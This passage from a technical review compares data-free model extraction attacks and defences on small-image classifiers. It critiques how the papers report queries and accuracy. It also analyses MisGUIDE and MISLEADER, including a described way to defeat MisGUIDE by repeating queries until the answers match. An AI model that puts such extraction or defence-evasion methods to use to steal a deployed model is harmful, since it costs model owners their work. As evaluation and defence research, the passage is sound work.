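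The victim matters as well, partly because it limits how accurate a faithful copy can be. MAZE and the attack by Truong and colleagues both have reported accuracies of about 89.9% on CIFAR-10 with 30 million queries. MAZE's victim was a ResNet-20 with 92.3% accuracy, so its student reached 97% of the victim's accuracy. Truong and colleagues attacked a ResNet-34 with 95.5% accuracy, so their student reached 94% of its victim's accuracy. MAZE is ahead on this ratio, which Kariyappa and colleagues use as their main result. Neither the accuracy nor the ratio is enough to tell which attack would do better against the same victim.

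Random variation between runs is too small to explain the conflicts above. Cheng and colleagues repeated each experiment five times and, with a ResNet-18 student, found a standard deviation of 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.8 on CIFAR-100. A 31-point gap on CIFAR-10 therefore could not be due to chance, although a lead of two or three points on CIFAR-100 could be if it comes from a single run.

### Queries that the budget leaves out

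A published query budget covers one run with settings the researchers have already chosen. Truong and colleagues' budgets exclude the queries used for tuning. They compared five values for the number of directions in the gradient estimate, and reaching 85% accuracy with all five took at least 70 million queries in total. The best setting needed 10 million fewer queries than the worst, so an attacker who repeated the comparison would use far more queries than it saved.

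The attacker could instead train a stand-in classifier on public images and tune the attack on that. Querying it takes only computing time, and the attacker has test images for it. However, the best settings may not carry over to the real victim. Kariyappa and colleagues found that a single direction worked best on Fashion-MNIST and SVHN but reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10. DisGUIDE and MetaDFME weight their class-balance term at 0.04 for CIFAR-100 and 0.2 for the other datasets, so an attacker with a new kind of victim would have to guess the weight.

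Tuning can also raise the reported accuracy without improving the method. Nguyen and colleagues chose two adaptation steps for MetaDFME because that setting did best on the CIFAR-10 test images, which an attacker wouldn't have. They compare the resulting 85.2% with DisGUIDE's 81.8%.

### Reporting the best moment

Researchers who test the student throughout a run can report either its final accuracy or its highest. Fang and colleagues report the highest. They tested the student after every 50 iterations, so the figure for each CIFAR-10 run is the highest of 500 test results.

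A student's highest measured accuracy during training can be several points above its average. Suppose its accuracy averages 85% and fluctuates with a standard deviation of two points. If the fluctuations are independent and normally distributed, the highest of 50 measurements will be about 89.5%. An attacker without test images couldn't tell which point in training produced it.

In Fang and colleagues' distillation experiments the effect is probably small, because accuracy usually fluctuates little once the learning rate is low. It could be much larger in extraction. Nguyen and colleagues' confidence intervals imply that DisGUIDE's accuracy on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of about 2.6 points in the last quarter of the attack, compared with about 1.25 for MetaDFME. Under the same assumptions, choosing the best of the roughly 49 measurements would give:

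| | Mean over the last quarter | Final accuracy | Estimated best measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DisGUIDE | 80.9% | 81.8% | about 87% |
| MetaDFME | 83.0% | 85.2% | about 86% |

The last column is a rough estimate, and it is too high if the fluctuations are mostly sudden drops. Still, it shows that reporting the best measurement favours unstable attacks and could reverse the ranking of two methods. Nguyen and colleagues report the final accuracy, which is closer to what an attacker would get.

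### Small images and convolutional networks

The attacks in these comparisons all target classifiers of very small images. Kariyappa and colleagues used greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels and colour images of 32 by 32, with 10 to 43 classes. Truong and colleagues used SVHN and CIFAR-10. Two 2025 papers, by Cheng and colleagues and by Nguyen and colleagues, go up to the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, whose images are also small. The victims and students are all convolutional networks, mostly ResNets and LeNets. Nguyen and colleagues say they did not test ImageNet or other architectures, and Cheng and colleagues call for tests of their defence on larger datasets.

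Larger images make it harder to estimate the victim's gradient. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet classifiers, has 150,528 values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. The typical cosine between a random direction and the true gradient falls from 0.018 to about 0.0026, so each estimate is about a seventh as well aligned with the true gradient. Attacks that train the generator on two students avoid this problem, but their generators still have to produce useful large images.

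Distillation experiments have gone further, but with access to the teacher's weights. Fang and colleagues used images of 128 by 128 pixels and 101 classes, and also tested segmentation. They reduced and cropped CamVid's road scenes, which are 720 by 960 pixels, because large images are difficult to generate. On the indoor scenes of NYUv2, their student scored 0.364 for the overlap between predicted and true regions, compared with 0.380 for a student distilled on the original data and 0.517 for the teacher. These results suggest that a generator can produce useful images at that size if it has exact gradients, which an extraction attacker lacks.

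### Misleading answers to unusual queries

The discussion so far assumes that the victim model returns its unaltered outputs. If the owner returns false outputs instead, the student trains on false labels. When the generator also learns from the victim's outputs, its gradient becomes unreliable too.

Gurve and colleagues' defence, MisGUIDE, tries to give false answers only to attackers. It relies on the fact that generated images usually look unlike the victim's training data. A Vision Transformer, an image network pretrained on a large photograph collection and then fine-tuned on the victim's data, turns each query into a list of 1,024 numbers, $e$. For each class $c$, the owner has already computed the average $\mu_c$ of these lists over the training images and their covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$, which records how the numbers vary together. The defence then measures how far the query is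 from the nearest class:

$$\min_c \; (e - \mu_c)^{\top} \Sigma_c^{-1} (e - \mu_c)$$

For a single number instead of 1,024, this distance is the squared difference from the class average divided by the variance. A query at 16 has a distance of 9 from a class with average 10 and variance 4, but 36 if the variance is 1. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the defence treats the query as suspicious and returns a random answer with probability $p$. Otherwise it returns the victim's true answer.

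The experiments presumably used some variation of the published formulas, which need some correction. The pseudocode draws the random number that decides the answer from a normal distribution, so half of suspicious queries would get random answers even at $p = 0$. According to the text, none would, which requires a uniform distribution. The distance also can't be computed as written for CIFAR-100, because 500 training images per class are too few to give an invertible 1,024 × 1,024 covariance matrix.

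Gurve and colleagues obtained these results on CIFAR-10 with $p = 0.7$. Adaptive Misinformation, an earlier defence, alters the answers to all unusual queries.

| | No defence | Adaptive Misinformation | MisGUIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, Truong and colleagues' attack, soft labels | 88.4% | 14.0% | 22.5% |
| Student, DisGUIDE, soft labels | 94.2% | 13.4% | 24.3% |
| Student, DisGUIDE, hard labels | 87.5% | 22.6% | 27.3% |
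| *Accuracy for honest users* | *95.5%* | *77.2%* | *91.8%* |

MisGUIDE lowers accuracy for honest users by 3.7 points, compared with 18.3 for Adaptive Misinformation, but leaves the student slightly more accurate. If the victim classifies suspicious and ordinary test images equally well, a 3.7-point loss means the detector flags about 6% of honest queries. Every query must also pass through the Vision Transformer, which adds to the owner's computing costs.

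The damage to the gradient estimate should be severe. The attacker compares the victim's answers to two almost identical images, and if the detector flags both, the chance that both answers are true is $0.3^2$, or 9%. In the other 91% of cases, the loss may change by about 1 for reasons unrelated to the image. Dividing that change by the step of 0.001 gives a slope of about 1,000, far larger than any real slope.

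But false labels alone are enough to ruin a copy's accuracy. DisGUIDE's generator learns only from the two students, so its gradient stays exact, yet DisGUIDE's accuracy falls almost as far. Cheng and colleagues also tested a defence that adds random noise to the victim's probabilities, and Truong and colleagues' attack still reached 84.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Fresh noise on every answer should have obscured the slopes there too. Either the noise was nearly the same for neighbouring images, or the attack depends less on accurate slopes than Truong and colleagues' sign-flipping test suggests.

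An attacker who knew about MisGUIDE could get around much of it by repeating queries. In the pseudocode, the defence chooses anew for each query whether to return the true answer or a random one. With soft labels, true answers to the same query are identical, while random answers almost never match. The attacker could therefore repeat each query until two answers match, which takes about seven attempts on average at $p = 0.7$. That would raise a budget of 20 million queries to about 133 million, but it would recover nearly all the true answers. Hard labels are harder to check because two random answers can match by chance. With ten classes, however, the true class is returned 37% of the time and each of the others only 7%, so the most frequent label over enough repeats would usually be the true one. The owner could respond by always giving the same false answer to the same image, but Gurve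 and colleagues test neither the attack nor this response.

### A model that is harder to copy

Cheng and colleagues argue that detecting unusual queries is unreliable, because attackers may have images similar to the victim's training data. Their defence, MISLEADER, treats every query alike. The owner replaces the victim $V$ with a new model $\tilde V$ and trains it against a simulated attacker's student $S$:

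$$\min_{\tilde V} \max_{S} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[\mathcal{L}(V(x), \tilde V(x))\right] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \tilde P}\left[\mathcal{L}(S(x), \tilde V(x))\right]$$

The first term keeps the new model close to the original on real images from $P$. The second rewards it for being hard to imitate on altered images from $\tilde P$, which the owner makes by cropping, flipping, distorting and recolouring the training images. The simulated student first takes some steps to imitate the new model, and then the new model takes a step to make that imitation worse without losing accuracy. This makes the defence a two-player game. A full version would include the attacker's generator as a third player, but Cheng and colleagues use the altered images in place of its queries.

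They train three such models with different architectures and return the average of their probabilities. They mix architectures because a student copies a model more accurately when the two share one. When Cheng and colleagues attacked each defended model separately, the most accurate copy was always the one with the same architecture.

They tested the defence against both Truong and colleagues' soft-label attack and DFMS-HL, the hard-label attack that guides its generator with proxy images.

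| Attack | Student | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, MISLEADER | CIFAR-100, undefended | CIFAR-100, MISLEADER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | ResNet-18 | 87.4% | 40.7% | 58.7% | 15.3% |
| Soft labels | MobileNetV2 | 75.2% | 39.8% | 28.4% | 7.7% |
| Soft labels | DenseNet-121 | 73.9% | 31.7% | 27.3% | 4.9% |
| Hard labels | ResNet-18 | 84.7% | 71.0% | 72.6% | 55.8% |
| Hard labels | MobileNetV2 | 79.3% | 67.5% | 62.7% | 46.0% |
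| Hard labels | DenseNet-121 | 68.9% | 60.4% | 63.6% | 45.8% |

For this CIFAR-10 victim, the defence reduces accuracy from 87.4% to 40.7% under the soft-label attack, but only from 84.7% to 71.0% under the hard-label attack. This is probably because the defended model still gives the right top class on most real images, so its misleading information must be mainly in the other probabilities. An attacker with soft labels can ignore those probabilities and run the hard-label attack, so the smaller drop is closer to the protection the defence actually provides.

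On MNIST, MISLEADER reduced a student's accuracy from 98.8% to 11.8%, about what it would get by giving the same digit every time. In Fang and colleagues' distillation tests, a student trained on random noise reached 74.7% on MNIST with an undefended teacher. The much lower accuracy under MISLEADER suggests that the attack's training broke down, which different settings might have prevented. Cheng and colleagues leave attackers who adapt to the defence for future work.

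Accuracy for honest users rises from 94.9% to 95.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.7% to 78.2% on CIFAR-100, probably because averaging several models corrects some of their individual errors. Averaging requires extra training and running three networks for every query. Customers who rely on the full probabilities might find them less trustworthy, which the accuracy figures wouldn't show.

Cheng and colleagues support the design with their Wasserstein bound on the gap between the student's errors on real and generated images. The bound assumes a limit on how quickly the loss changes with the two networks' outputs. The KL divergence, which the defence uses in training, violates this assumption when the student's probabilities can be arbitrarily close to zero, because the logarithm is then unbounded.

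Cheng and colleagues reason that a varied ensemble may push the generated images further from the real ones, which increases the Wasserstein distance and makes copying harder. But the bound gives only an upper limit on the difference in error, so a larger distance allows a larger difference without causing one. A student identical to the victim would have no error at any distance. The bound also concerns the original victim $V$, while the attacker trains the student to match $\tilde V$. Measuring the distance with and without the ensemble would at least test the first step of the argument, but they don't report these measurements.
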